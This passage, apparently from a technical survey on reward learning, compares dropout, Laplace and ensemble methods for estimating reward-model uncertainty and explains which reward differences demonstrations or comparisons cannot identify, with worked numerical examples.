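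*RewardUQ* describes a version for language models that has no separate reward network. A language model tuned on comparisons implies a reward for each response. This reward is a constant times the log of the ratio between the response's probability after tuning and its probability before, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. This version puts a dropout layer just before the model's final layer, and each mask gives a slightly different implied reward. During training, both responses in a pair share a mask.

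### Dropout as variational inference

Variational inference replaces a posterior that is too hard to compute with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. In Gal and Ghahramani's reading, dropout defines such a family. Let $M_i$ be the trained weight matrix of layer $i$ and $\rho$ the probability of dropping a unit. A random draw from the family is

$$W_i=M_i\,\mathrm{diag}(m_{i1},m_{i2},\dots),\qquad m_{ij}=\begin{cases}0&\text{with probability }\rho\\1&\text{with probability }1-\rho.\end{cases}$$

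Call this distribution $q$, and write $\omega$ for all the weights together. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far $q$ is from the posterior, and up to a constant it equals

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log P(D\mid\omega)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,P(\omega)\big).$$

The first term favours fitting the data under random masks. Drawing one mask per data point gives an unbiased estimate of it, and that estimate is the ordinary dropout loss. The second term keeps $q$ near the prior. For a Gaussian prior with variance $1/\ell^2$ and a fixed $\rho$, it is approximately $\frac{(1-\rho)\ell^2}{2}\lVert M_i\rVert^2$ for each layer, which is weight decay. Training with dropout and suitable weight decay therefore minimises the divergence.

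The argument covers networks of any depth, provided that dropout comes before every layer of weights. The posterior is that of a deep Gaussian process, a related probabilistic model. Minimising the divergence finds the best member of the family, but even that member can be a poor match for the posterior. With a fixed $\rho$, every weight is either at its trained value or at zero, always with the same odds.

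Gal and Ghahramani illustrated the method on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa. At a point far beyond the training data, a network with dropout switched off confidently predicted a nonsensical value. Monte Carlo dropout also predicted a nonsensical value, but with a wide spread. The width of the spread depended on the network's design. They plotted a band of two standard deviations for a network of rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a network of smooth tanh units, they plotted eight to make the band easier to see.

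### More data need not mean less spread

Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the dropout distribution doesn't concentrate as data accumulate, and he and his colleagues restated this as a lemma in a 2018 paper. Suppose the training loss is an average over the data, and the dropout rate and regularizer are fixed. Copying every data point many times then leaves the average unchanged, so the trained weights and the dropout variance stay the same, whereas an exact posterior would narrow.

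Osband and colleagues call the lemma somewhat contrived. Its assumptions also differ from those of Gal and Ghahramani's theory, in which the weight decay added to the average loss gets weaker as the data set grows. The vase example is a fairer test because its total penalty stays fixed as ratings accumulate.

Recall that the reward is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, with features for "in the centre" and "above the cup", and that both weights have prior $N(0,1)$. A person gives $n$ ratings of 1, each with noise variance 1, to vases in the centre with no cup below. Apply dropout with $\rho=0.5$ to the two inputs, and double any input that stays on so that its average is unchanged. A vase in the centre then gets a reward of $2w_1$ or 0 with equal probability. The mean is $w_1$ and the variance is $w_1^2$, so the expected squared error on a rating of 1 is $(1-w_1)^2+w_1^2$. With the same weight decay as before,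 training minimises

$$n\big[(1-w_1)^2+w_1^2\big]+w_1^2,$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $w_1=n/(2n+1)$. The dropout variance is the square of this.

| Ratings $n$ | Posterior variance $1/(n+1)$ | Dropout variance at $\rho=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The dropout variance rises toward 0.25 as ratings accumulate. More ratings pull $w_1$ away from zero, and the prediction changes more when the mask removes a larger weight. The mean is also wrong. It approaches 0.5 although every rating was 1, because each additional rating also adds to the loss from a large weight. Replacing ordinary weight decay with Gal and Ghahramani's own penalty gives variances of 0.06 for one rating and 0.21 for ten, with the same limit of 0.25.

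The dropout variance that remains with unlimited data depends on the network. Suppose the input contains $K$ copies of the feature "in the centre", and dropout drops each copy independently. Training spreads the weight evenly over the copies, so dropping one changes the prediction less. The variance approaches $K/(K+1)^2$ as the data grow, which is 0.25 for one copy and about 0.01 for a hundred. Large networks have many partly redundant units, so their dropout variance may be small whether or not the data determine the reward.

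### Learning the dropout rate

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that a fixed dropout rate is a problem, because the network can then reduce its uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which it needs to fit the data. They propose that the rate should fall toward zero as data accumulate. One can search for a good rate by training many networks and comparing them on held-out data, but this takes a lot of compute for large models, especially if each layer has its own rate.

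They learn the rate by gradient descent together with the weights. The variational objective already contains the term they need, which drops out of ordinary training because it is constant when $\rho$ is fixed. This is the entropy

$$\mathcal H(\rho)=-\rho\log\rho-(1-\rho)\log(1-\rho),$$

multiplied by the number of units to which the rate applies. The entropy is highest at $\rho=0.5$, so this term pushes the rate up toward one half, while the loss on the data pushes it down. More data strengthen the second force and wider layers strengthen the first.

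A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient with respect to $\rho$, so Gal and colleagues replace each entry with a smooth approximation. They draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

$$\tilde d=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),$$

where $\tilde d$ near 1 means that the unit is almost entirely off. At a low temperature $t$, most values lie close to 0 or 1, but $\tilde d$ still changes smoothly with $\rho$.

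To test this, they fitted networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units to noisy points on a straight line. As the data grew from 10 points to 10,000, the epistemic standard deviation fell, and the learned dropout rates fell from about 0.5 in every layer to between 0.2 and 0.4. This answers the basic form of the objection, because the spread now depends on the amount of data.

Whether the spread falls at the right speed is a separate matter. Osband and colleagues note that Concrete Dropout has no guarantee on its rate of convergence or on its error relative to exact inference. The vase example shows how large the error can be. Give the first input its own learned rate, and let $a$ be its weight when it is on. With Gal and colleagues' objective and a prior variance of 1, training minimises

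$$\frac n2\big[(1-\rho)(1-a)^2+\rho\big]+\frac{1-\rho}{2}a^2-\mathcal H(\rho).$$

The best weight is $a=n/(n+1)$ for any rate, and the best rate is then

$$\rho=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(\tfrac{n^2}{2(n+1)}\big)}.$$

After one rating the learned dropout rate is 0.44 and the variance, $\rho(1-\rho)a^2$, is 0.06. After ten ratings the rate is 0.01 and the variance is 0.009, about a tenth of the correct 0.091. The posterior variance falls like $1/n$, but the dropout variance falls exponentially. Learning the rate therefore makes dropout greatly understate the uncertainty as ratings accumulate, whereas with a fixed rate the variance didn't shrink enough.

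### Where dropout puts its spread

Dropout has a different problem with the second weight. No rating so far has involved the cup, so weight decay takes $w_2$ to zero, and switching off an input whose weight is zero changes nothing. Dropout therefore gives no uncertainty about the value of being above the cup, even though the posterior variance is still 1. Learning the dropout rate doesn't help.

With the cup directly below the centre, the ratings again give information about the sum $w_1+w_2$ but not the difference $w_1-w_2$. Dropout at $\rho=0.5$ gives both weights the value $n/(3n+1)$. Because the two masks are independent, the sum and the difference have the same dropout variance, $2n^2/(3n+1)^2$. After ten ratings this is 0.21, while the posterior variance is 0.10 for the sum and 2 for the difference. In this case the dropout spread does not show which of the two quantities the ratings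 have constrained.

Another restriction applies to networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units and dropout on those units. Let $v_j$ be the output weight of unit $j$ and $h_j(x)$ its activation. The dropout variance is a constant times

$$\sum_j v_j^2\,h_j(x)^2.$$

Each $h_j(x)^2$ is convex in the input, so the sum is convex too. Along a straight line between two inputs, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends. If demonstrations cover tables with the cup on the far left and the far right, and the spread is small for both, the spread can't be large for a table with the cup in the middle, even if no demonstration shows one. The proof doesn't extend to deeper networks.

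### The last-layer Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from the posterior itself. Take a reward model with a linear head on a frozen backbone, and let $z$ be the backbone's features for an input $x$, so that the reward is $\theta^\top z$. Give $\theta$ a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$ in every direction. For comparison $i$, let $\Delta z_i$ be the features of the preferred option minus those of the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta=1$, the negative logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

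$$L(\theta)=-\sum_i\log\sigma(\theta^\top\Delta z_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

Training finds the minimum $\hat\theta$, which is the most probable head. The first derivative of $L$ is

$$\nabla L(\theta)=-\sum_i\big[1-\sigma(\theta^\top\Delta z_i)\big]\Delta z_i+\lambda\theta,$$

and it is zero at $\hat\theta$. Near the minimum, $L$ is therefore approximately a quadratic bowl whose shape comes from the matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian:

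$$H=\sum_i g_i\,\Delta z_i\Delta z_i^\top+\lambda I,\qquad g_i=\sigma(\hat\theta^\top\Delta z_i)\big[1-\sigma(\hat\theta^\top\Delta z_i)\big].$$

A distribution with a quadratic negative log-probability is Gaussian, so the approximate posterior is $N(\hat\theta,H^{-1})$. The standard deviation of the reward is $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$, and that of the difference in reward between two options is $\sqrt{\Delta z^\top H^{-1}\Delta z}$.

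The factor $g_i$ is the slope of the sigmoid at the predicted reward difference. It is 0.25 when the two options have equal predicted reward and approaches zero as the difference grows in either direction. A comparison with a large predicted difference therefore adds little to $H$. This makes sense, because an answer that almost every plausible reward function predicts does little to distinguish between those functions.

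The head is small enough to calculate $H$ exactly. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies the method to a language reward model whose head has about 512 parameters, so $H$ has some 262,000 entries. The full network has about 70 million weights, and its Hessian would have nearly $5\times10^{15}$ entries. $H$ is computed after training, without changing how the model is trained.

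### What one and a hundred comparisons settle

Let $\lambda=1$ and $\Delta z=(1,0)$, so the comparison involves only the first feature. For $n$ identical comparisons with the same answer, the minimum satisfies $\hat\theta_1=n\,[1-\sigma(\hat\theta_1)]$. One comparison gives $\hat\theta_1=0.401$ and a slope of 0.240. The first entry of $H$ is then 1.240, and the standard deviation of $\theta_1$ is $1/\sqrt{1.240}$, or about 0.90. The standard deviation of $\theta_2$ stays at 1, its prior value.

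After 100 identical comparisons, $\hat\theta_1$ is 3.359 and the slope is only 0.032. The first entry of $H$ is 4.25 and the standard deviation is 0.49. The standard deviation is still this large because a hundred unanimous answers show that the first option is much better without showing how much better. The probability of the preferred answer is well determined: it is 0.97, and shifting $\hat\theta_1$ by one standard deviation either way keeps it between 0.95 and 0.98. Numerical integration of the exact posterior gives standard deviations of 0.91 and 0.50, so the Laplace approximation is accurate in this case.

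Active-learning methods choose which comparisons to ask for, and some of them leave out the slopes. The slopes change whenever $\hat\theta$ changes, so with them the whole sum must be recomputed after each update. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work by Das and colleagues in setting every $g_i$ to 1, so new comparisons can be added one at a time.

| Comparisons | Exact posterior | Laplace with slopes | Laplace without slopes |
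|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

The entries are standard deviations of $\theta_1$. Without the slopes, the standard deviation after 100 comparisons is about a fifth of the correct one, because the shortcut treats a hundred repetitions of an easy question as a hundred precise measurements of the reward. Multiplying all uncertainties by a constant doesn't fix this, since the standard deviation of $\theta_2$ is 1 in every column.

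The loss and the Hessian must also use the same scaling. Reward-model code often averages the loss over comparisons, and a penalty $\lambda$ on an average over $n$ comparisons is as strong as a penalty $n\lambda$ on a sum. *RewardUQ* defines its training loss as an average and its Hessian as a sum, with the same $\lambda$ in both. Taken literally, this recipe trains with one prior and computes the uncertainty with another. In the example with 100 comparisons, it would give $\hat\theta_1=0.401$ and, even with the slopes included, a standard deviation of 0.20.

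### A version for demonstrations

The same steps work for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning if the reward is linear. Let $f(\tau)$ be the total of each feature along trajectory $\tau$, and let the total reward be $\theta^\top f(\tau)$. The model of the expert is

$$P(\tau\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta^\top f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\tau'}e^{\theta^\top f(\tau')}.$$

With $N$ independent demonstrations $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N$ and the same Gaussian prior,

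$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta^\top f(\tau_i)+N\log Z(\theta)+\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is linear in $\theta$ and has no curvature. The first derivative of $\log Z$ is the mean of $f(\tau)$ over trajectories drawn from the model, and the second derivative is their covariance. Therefore

$$H=N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\hat\theta}\big[f(\tau)\big]+\lambda I .$$

This derivation assumes that the environment has no randomness, that every trajectory starts in the same state and has the same finite length, and that the features are fixed. If the demonstrations start in different states, each contributes the covariance for its own starting state. If the expert's confidence constant $c$ is not 1, the first term gains a factor of $c^2$. In an environment with random transitions, the causal version of the method has a different likelihood and needs its own derivation.

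The formula uses the covariance of trajectory features under the learned model, not across the recorded demonstrations. Five identical demonstrations have a sample covariance of zero, which would leave the spread at its prior value, as if there were no demonstrations. One can estimate the correct covariance by sampling trajectories from the learned policy and measuring how their features vary, without training the reward further.

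If the expert can only place the vase in the centre, with features $(1,0)$, or at the edge, with features $(0,0)$, the model gives the centre probability $\sigma(\theta_1)$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula for comparing the two places, so a hundred demonstrations of the centre give the same standard deviation as a hundred comparisons, 0.49. In larger problems, a demonstration is a choice among all possible trajectories, so it can give information about many features at once.

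With the cup directly below the centre, the features of the two trajectories are $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$, so the trajectories don't differ in the direction of $\theta_1-\theta_2$. Ten demonstrations reduce the standard deviation of $\theta_1+\theta_2$ from 1.41 to 0.83 and leave that of $\theta_1-\theta_2$ at 1.41. The Laplace approximation thus distinguishes the combination of parameters that the demonstrations constrain from the one they don't, which neither dropout nor an ensemble with weight decay did. It needs only one training run, and because $L$ has a single minimum, the result doesn't depend on the random seed once training has converged.

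The width along the open direction still comes entirely from $\lambda$. Like the scale of an ensemble's random starting weights, $\lambda$ need not reflect anyone's beliefs about the reward.

### Laplace over adapters

A last-layer approximation holds the backbone fixed. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) extends the approximation to LoRA adapters, which modify layers throughout the network. An adapter keeps a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds a product $BA$ of two thin matrices. Yang and colleagues train the adapter on comparisons in the ordinary way, then place a Gaussian around its trained weights $\hat\theta$.

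The reward isn't linear in these weights, so a Gaussian over the weights doesn't give a Gaussian over rewards. The remedy is to replace the network by its tangent at $\hat\theta$:

$$R_\theta(x)\approx R_{\hat\theta}(x)+J(x)^\top(\theta-\hat\theta),$$

where $J(x)$ is the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter weights. The reward of $x$ then has mean $R_{\hat\theta}(x)$ and variance $J(x)^\top H^{-1}J(x)$. The formulas for the head carry over with $J$ in place of $z$, so the curvature from comparisons is

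$$H=\sum_i g_i\,\Delta J_i\,\Delta J_i^\top+\lambda I .$$

The exact Hessian would include another term for the network's own curvature, which can make the total curvature negative in some directions, where no Gaussian fits. Linearizing the network removes this term. According to Yang and colleagues, the linearized network also commonly gives better predictions than the original network with sampled weights.

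Even this $H$ is too large to store. In a layer with 3,584 inputs and an adapter of rank 8, the matrix $A$ has 28,672 weights, and the curvature matrix for those weights alone has 822 million entries. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) describes the approximations that make the method feasible. The first is a Kronecker factorization, which builds the large matrix out of two smaller ones. For $A$, the smaller matrices have $3{,}584^2$ and $8^2$ entries, about 12.8 million in total. Storing them for many layers still takes a lot of memory, so a truncated singular value decomposition keeps only the most important directions.

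Scoring with the adapter version is also slower than with a last-layer approximation, because each response needs a backward pass through the model to compute $J(x)$. But the adapter version represents small changes in the features. Its spread comes from a linearized network with an approximate curvature, and it is harder to tell which part of that spread an exact posterior would share.

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of such methods, groups Laplace with the post-hoc methods, which add uncertainty to an adapter that is already trained. Laplace is therefore easy to apply to an existing reward model, but it keeps whatever solution the training run found.

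### Far from the data

A network of rectified linear units is piecewise linear. If an input moves away from the data along a straight line, the features eventually grow in proportion to the distance $t$, so that $z\approx t\,u$ for some direction $u$. The reward predicted by a single trained network grows in magnitude with them. The predicted probability that the distant input is better than an ordinary option therefore approaches 1 or 0, although the training data contain nothing like the distant input.

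Kristiadi and colleagues studied the corresponding problem for classifiers in 2020. With a Gaussian over the head, the standard deviation $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$ also grows in proportion to $t$, so it keeps pace with the reward. The average probability then approaches the chance that $\theta^\top u$ is positive, which is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\theta^\top u}{\sqrt{u^\top H^{-1}u}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is always strictly between 0 and 1.

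The guarantee can be very weak. For $u=(1,0)$ in the earlier case, the limit after one comparison is 0.67, which is suitably far from certainty, but after 100 comparisons it is within a few parts in a trillion of 1. A model can therefore satisfy the theorem and still make practically certain predictions for inputs far outside its data.

This premise is doubtful for language reward models. A response is a string of tokens and can't move away to infinity, and most language models normalize their features before the final layer, so the features stay bounded. The standard deviation still never exceeds $\lVert z\rVert/\sqrt\lambda$. Within this bound, it depends on how the response's features compare with those in the training data, and a backbone can map a strange response to ordinary features.

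### One mode, local curvature, fixed features

The Gaussian covers only the region around one solution. If one training run would learn a reward based on the centre and another a reward based on the cup, a Laplace approximation around the first solution gives little or no weight to the second, and making it more accurate locally doesn't change that. Yang and colleagues propose an ensemble with a Laplace approximation around each member, which covers several solutions. They treat the $M$ members as independent and use $\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_m\Lambda_m$ as the variance of the average reward, where $\Lambda_m$ is the variance of member $m$.

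That formula is hard to defend as a posterior variance. The members learn from the same comparisons, so five of them don't contain five times as much evidence, yet the formula divides the variance by five if the members have equal variances. It also ignores how far apart their rewards are. If each member stands for one region of the posterior and all regions are equally probable, the variance is

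$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Lambda_m+\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(R_m-\bar R\big)^2,$$

where $R_m$ is the reward from member $m$ and $\bar R$ the average. Adding members makes this estimate more complete, but doesn't by itself make it smaller.

Even with a single mode, the curvature at the peak can misrepresent the rest of the distribution. In the earlier example of one comparison with $\Delta z=(1,0)$, changing the prior standard deviation to 10 ($\lambda=0.01$) gives a peak at 3.36 and a Laplace standard deviation of 4.85. The exact posterior has a mean of 7.85 and a standard deviation of 6.19. It is lopsided because the comparison makes negative values improbable but hardly constrains large positive ones. The probability that the rejected option is better is 24% under the Gaussian but only about 5% under the exact posterior. Brown and colleagues avoid this error by sampling the last layer's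 weights with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which doesn't assume a particular shape for the posterior.

The reported uncertainty depends on the backbone even with better sampling. Suppose the backbone has learned to detect the centre of the table and has no feature for the cup. A vase above the cup in the corner then has $z=0$. Every possible head gives it a reward of exactly zero, so the reported standard deviation is also zero, regardless of the width of the prior or the number of demonstrations.

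## Theory: reward differences that the data cannot settle

Different rewards can give the same probability to every possible demonstration or comparison, so even an exact posterior keeps some spread that more data can't remove. We need to know what each type of data can determine to tell equivalent rewards from reward ambiguity within this spread.

### Shaping, constants and scale

Ng, Harada and Russell described the best-known group of equivalent rewards in 1999. Choose a function $\Phi$, the potential, that assigns a number to every state and is zero wherever the task ends. Then replace the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in $s'$ with

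$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This is potential-based shaping. Whatever one step adds for its destination, the next step subtracts again. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that the discounted total of an $n$-step trajectory from $s_0$ to $s_n$ changes only by $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$. The value of every action in a state $s$ falls by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of the actions stays the same.

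Suppose an agent can walk from A through B to C, where the task ends, and there is no discounting. One ensemble member assigns the two steps rewards of 0 and 1, and another assigns them 2 and −1. These rewards differ by shaping with $\Phi(B)=2$ and a potential of zero at A and C. The return, or total reward, of the walk is 1 under both. If a shortcut from A to C has a reward of 0.5 under both members, the walk through B is better by 0.5 under both.

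Across this pair, each step's reward has a standard deviation of 1 (dividing by the number of members), while the return has a standard deviation of 0. The spread per step can therefore be large even when there is no doubt about what the agent should choose. If a cautious designer subtracts the standard deviation from the average reward at every step, the averages of 1 and 0 become 0 and −1. The walk then scores −1, and the agent takes the shortcut. An exact posterior would cause the same mistake if its prior gave both rewards equal weight, because the mistake comes from measuring uncertainty step by step.

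Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping if the task goes on forever and $\gamma<1$. If the task can end after different numbers of steps, the constant can change which route is best. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step gives the walk a return of −1 and the shortcut −0.5, so the shortcut becomes the better route.

Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the best policy, but it changes how often a noisy expert or labeller is expected to make mistakes. If the confidence constant $c$ or $\beta$ is known, the error rate gives information about the reward's scale. If it is unknown, doubling the reward and halving the constant leaves every probability the same, so no amount of data can determine the scale.

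### What demonstrations leave open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards explain an expert who maximises reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy, or randomness, of the action choices. This is the maximum-entropy expert from the first section, with $\lambda$ in the role of $1/c$. If the expert's policy is $\pi$ and the transition probabilities are $T$, the compatible rewards are

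$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. Each choice of $v$ gives one reward, and $v$ is then the value function, the expected future total from each state including the entropy bonus. The terms with $v$ amount to shaping with the potential $-v$, averaged over the possible next states.

Counting the unknowns makes the result plausible. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The policy gives only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves 10 free numbers, one per state.

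The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, known $\lambda$, discounting and transitions, and an exactly known policy that gives every action a positive probability. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for the expert that Ramachandran and Amir assumed, and for rewards that may depend on the next state. Letting rewards depend on the next state adds another ambiguity. If an action leads to two states with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 for reaching them have the same average as 5 and −3, so the expert behaves the same way under either pair. Recorded trajectories also can't determine the reward of anything the expert could never reach.

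An expert who never makes mistakes reveals less about the reward than one who sometimes does. Even with unlimited demonstrations, any reward fits if it makes the same actions optimal in the states that the expert visits. In the other states the reward is almost arbitrary, except that it can't be so high that going there would have been better. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition for recovering the reward from several experts. The condition holds for penalties other than entropy, but not for experts who always take the best action, because their choices don't show how much better that action was.

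### Why another environment helps

Rewards that are equivalent in one environment may not be equivalent in another. Suppose the members score states and actions, and a landslide changes the route so that the first step of the walk leads directly from A to C. One member assigns that step 0 and the other assigns it 2, while both still assign the shortcut 0.5. The members now rank the two routes differently, so their disagreement about the first step has become reward ambiguity.

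For the same reason, demonstrations in the changed environment help distinguish the two rewards. With $\lambda=1$, the expert takes the walk in the original environment with probability 0.62 under either reward. After the landslide, the expert takes the altered step with probability 0.38 under one reward and 0.82 under the other.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can determine the reward up to an added constant if the expert has the same reward in both and the environments differ enough in their transitions or discounting. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that identification fails if one can shape the reward differently in the two environments and still get the same function. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations must also be well conditioned. If the environments are nearly alike,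 small errors in the estimated policies can produce large errors in the reward, so an identifiable reward may still be very uncertain in practice.

Another way to remove the freedom is to let the reward depend only on the state, as in Wulfmeier and colleagues' network. Suppose each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, and call two states linked if the agent can choose between them in a single step from some other state. Cao and colleagues show that if a state-only reward explains the maximum-entropy policy, it is unique up to a constant exactly when chains of these links connect all the states. So an ensemble that learns state-only rewards from demonstrations may have less meaningless spread than one that scores states and actions. But this restriction is wrong if the expert cares about the action as well as the result.

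### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons can determine more, depending on what people compare. Skalse and colleagues find that if labellers judge whole trajectories, unlimited Bradley-Terry data with a known $\beta$ leave undetermined only the rewards of unreachable transitions and shaping whose potential is the same in every starting state. If labellers also judge all possible fragments, including single steps, the data rule out shaping too. For example, a labeller might compare the two steps of the walk from A to C. The probability of preferring the second step is 0.73 if the rewards are 0 and 1, but 0.05 if they are 2 and −1, so a few labels would be strong evidence for one of these reward functions over the other.

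Whether labels on fragments can separate two rewards that differ by shaping terms depends on how people judge the fragments. A labeller may give credit for a good final position as well as for the reward collected on the way. That credit can cancel the shaping terms, and then the labels no longer separate the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues' results also assume that the data come from the modelled process, which they point out real people are unlikely to follow exactly.

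Noise makes comparisons more informative in these theorems. Under the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta=1$, a 73% majority corresponds to a reward difference of 1 and a 95% majority to a difference of 3. Labellers who never make mistakes would reveal only the order of the rewards. Suppose they rank three outcomes whose rewards could be either 0, 1 and 3 or 0, 2 and 3. An even gamble between the worst and best outcomes is worth 1.5. That is more than the middle outcome under the first set of rewards and less under the second, so the complete ranking doesn't determine which the agent should choose.

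| Unlimited data from | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a noisy expert, $c$ known | Shaping; how an action's average reward divides among its outcomes; unreachable transitions |
| Demonstrations by an expert who is always optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the visited states |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, $\beta$ known | Shaping with one potential for all starting states; unreachable transitions |
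| Noisy comparisons of all fragments, $\beta$ known | Impossible transitions only |

### A constant for every prompt

Language reward models have a simpler version of the same problem, because labellers never compare responses to different prompts. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant $C(x)$ to the reward of every response to $x$ leaves the likelihood of every comparison unchanged, because the constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Each ensemble member may therefore have its own constant for each prompt.

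Suppose three members score two responses as follows. The centred columns subtract each member's average score for the pair.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Difference | Response 1, centred | Response 2, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Member 3 | −3 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The members are evenly divided about which response is better, but the raw standard deviation is 4 for response 1 and 2 for response 2. A rule that subtracts the standard deviation from the average would therefore choose response 2. A rule that uses the lowest score would also choose response 2, because member 3 has the lowest constant and gives both responses their lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues call order statistics such as the minimum and the median meaningless in this situation. Once the scores are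 centred, both rules give a tie.

Their remedy, which *RewardUQ* later adopted, adds the squared sum of each pair's rewards to the training loss:

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-)\big)^2,$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ is the other one and $\eta$ is a small positive number. To see how it works, write the two rewards as $C+d/2$ and $C-d/2$. The likelihood depends only on $d$, and the penalty equals $4\eta C^2$. If the network can adjust $C$ freely for each prompt, training moves it to zero without changing $d$. *RewardUQ* describes this as a crucial step that is often overlooked, since ensembles trained without it can have large standard deviations that nobody intended.

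If a prompt has more than two responses, the penalty also shrinks the reward differences that labellers meant to express. For example, with three responses and a comparison for each pair, the three sums can't all be zero unless all the rewards are zero. A small $\eta$ limits this shrinkage. For new prompts, the constant need not be zero and may again differ between members.

Centring also doesn't make rewards comparable across prompts. A pair of excellent responses and a pair of terrible ones both get an average reward of zero. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on ratings of individual responses don't have this problem, because the label determines the level of the score as well as the differences.

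### Agreement that comes from the regularizer

Meaningless constants and shaping make the spread too large. A shared regularizer can make it too small, as weight decay did in the vase example, where every member learned the same reward.

Cao and colleagues argue that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly treat the value function $v$ as constant, which amounts to assuming that the expert looks only one step ahead. If all ensemble members treat $v$ as constant, shaping adds no spread between them. This is useful as long as the environment stays the same, but the same mechanism also removes disagreement that matters.

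Suppose an expert starts at a fork. The right-hand path is worth 1. The left-hand path leads to a room where the expert must open one of two boxes, one worth 0 and the other −5. Only the expert knows which is which. With $c=5$ and no discounting, the expert goes left with a probability of about 0.7%, so the chance that the expert never enters the room in 100 demonstrations is roughly even. If that happens, the demonstrations fit equally well whichever box is worth −5.

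If we consider only these two possibilities and give them equal prior probability, their posterior probabilities are also equal. The difference in reward between the boxes is then equally likely to be 5 or −5, so its standard deviation is 5. Suppose we train an ensemble with a separate reward for each box and a penalty on squared rewards. The likelihood and the penalty treat the boxes in the same way, so every fully trained member gives them the same reward. The ensemble therefore shows no uncertainty about the difference, even though an agent placed in the room has a 50% chance of opening the bad box.

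With unlimited demonstrations, a noisy expert would eventually enter the room by mistake and reveal which box is better, but an expert who never makes mistakes would never enter it. Identifiability theorems describe what unlimited data can determine, so they don't bound the uncertainty that remains after 100 demonstrations.

In a neural network, the architecture has a similar effect. If all members process the pictures of the boxes with the same features, they may all generalize from the paths to the boxes in the same way. Skalse and colleagues note that when the states reachable in deployment are very different from those reachable in training, the learned reward in deployment depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some solutions over others. Different random starts can preserve disagreement about the boxes, but they also preserve differences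 due to shaping. The total spread is therefore a poor guide to how much of the relevant ambiguity the ensemble has captured.

### Why one standard deviation per score is not enough

An agent chooses between options, so it needs the uncertainty of a difference or of a return. For two scores $R_1$ and $R_2$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(R_1-R_2)=\mathrm{Var}(R_1)+\mathrm{Var}(R_2)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R_1,R_2).$$

The covariance is positive if members that score one option above average tend to do the same for the other. The variance of a trajectory's return is the sum of its steps' variances plus twice the covariance of each pair of steps. In the walk from A to C, each step has a variance of 1 and the covariance is −1, so the variance of the return is $1+1-2=0$.

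If a method reports only the standard deviations $u_1$ and $u_2$, we know only that the standard deviation of the difference is between $|u_1-u_2|$ and $u_1+u_2$. For the centred scores in the table, that range is 0 to 2. The actual value is 2, because the members that score one response higher score the other lower. Assuming independence would give 1.41, which is too small here but too large for the walk.

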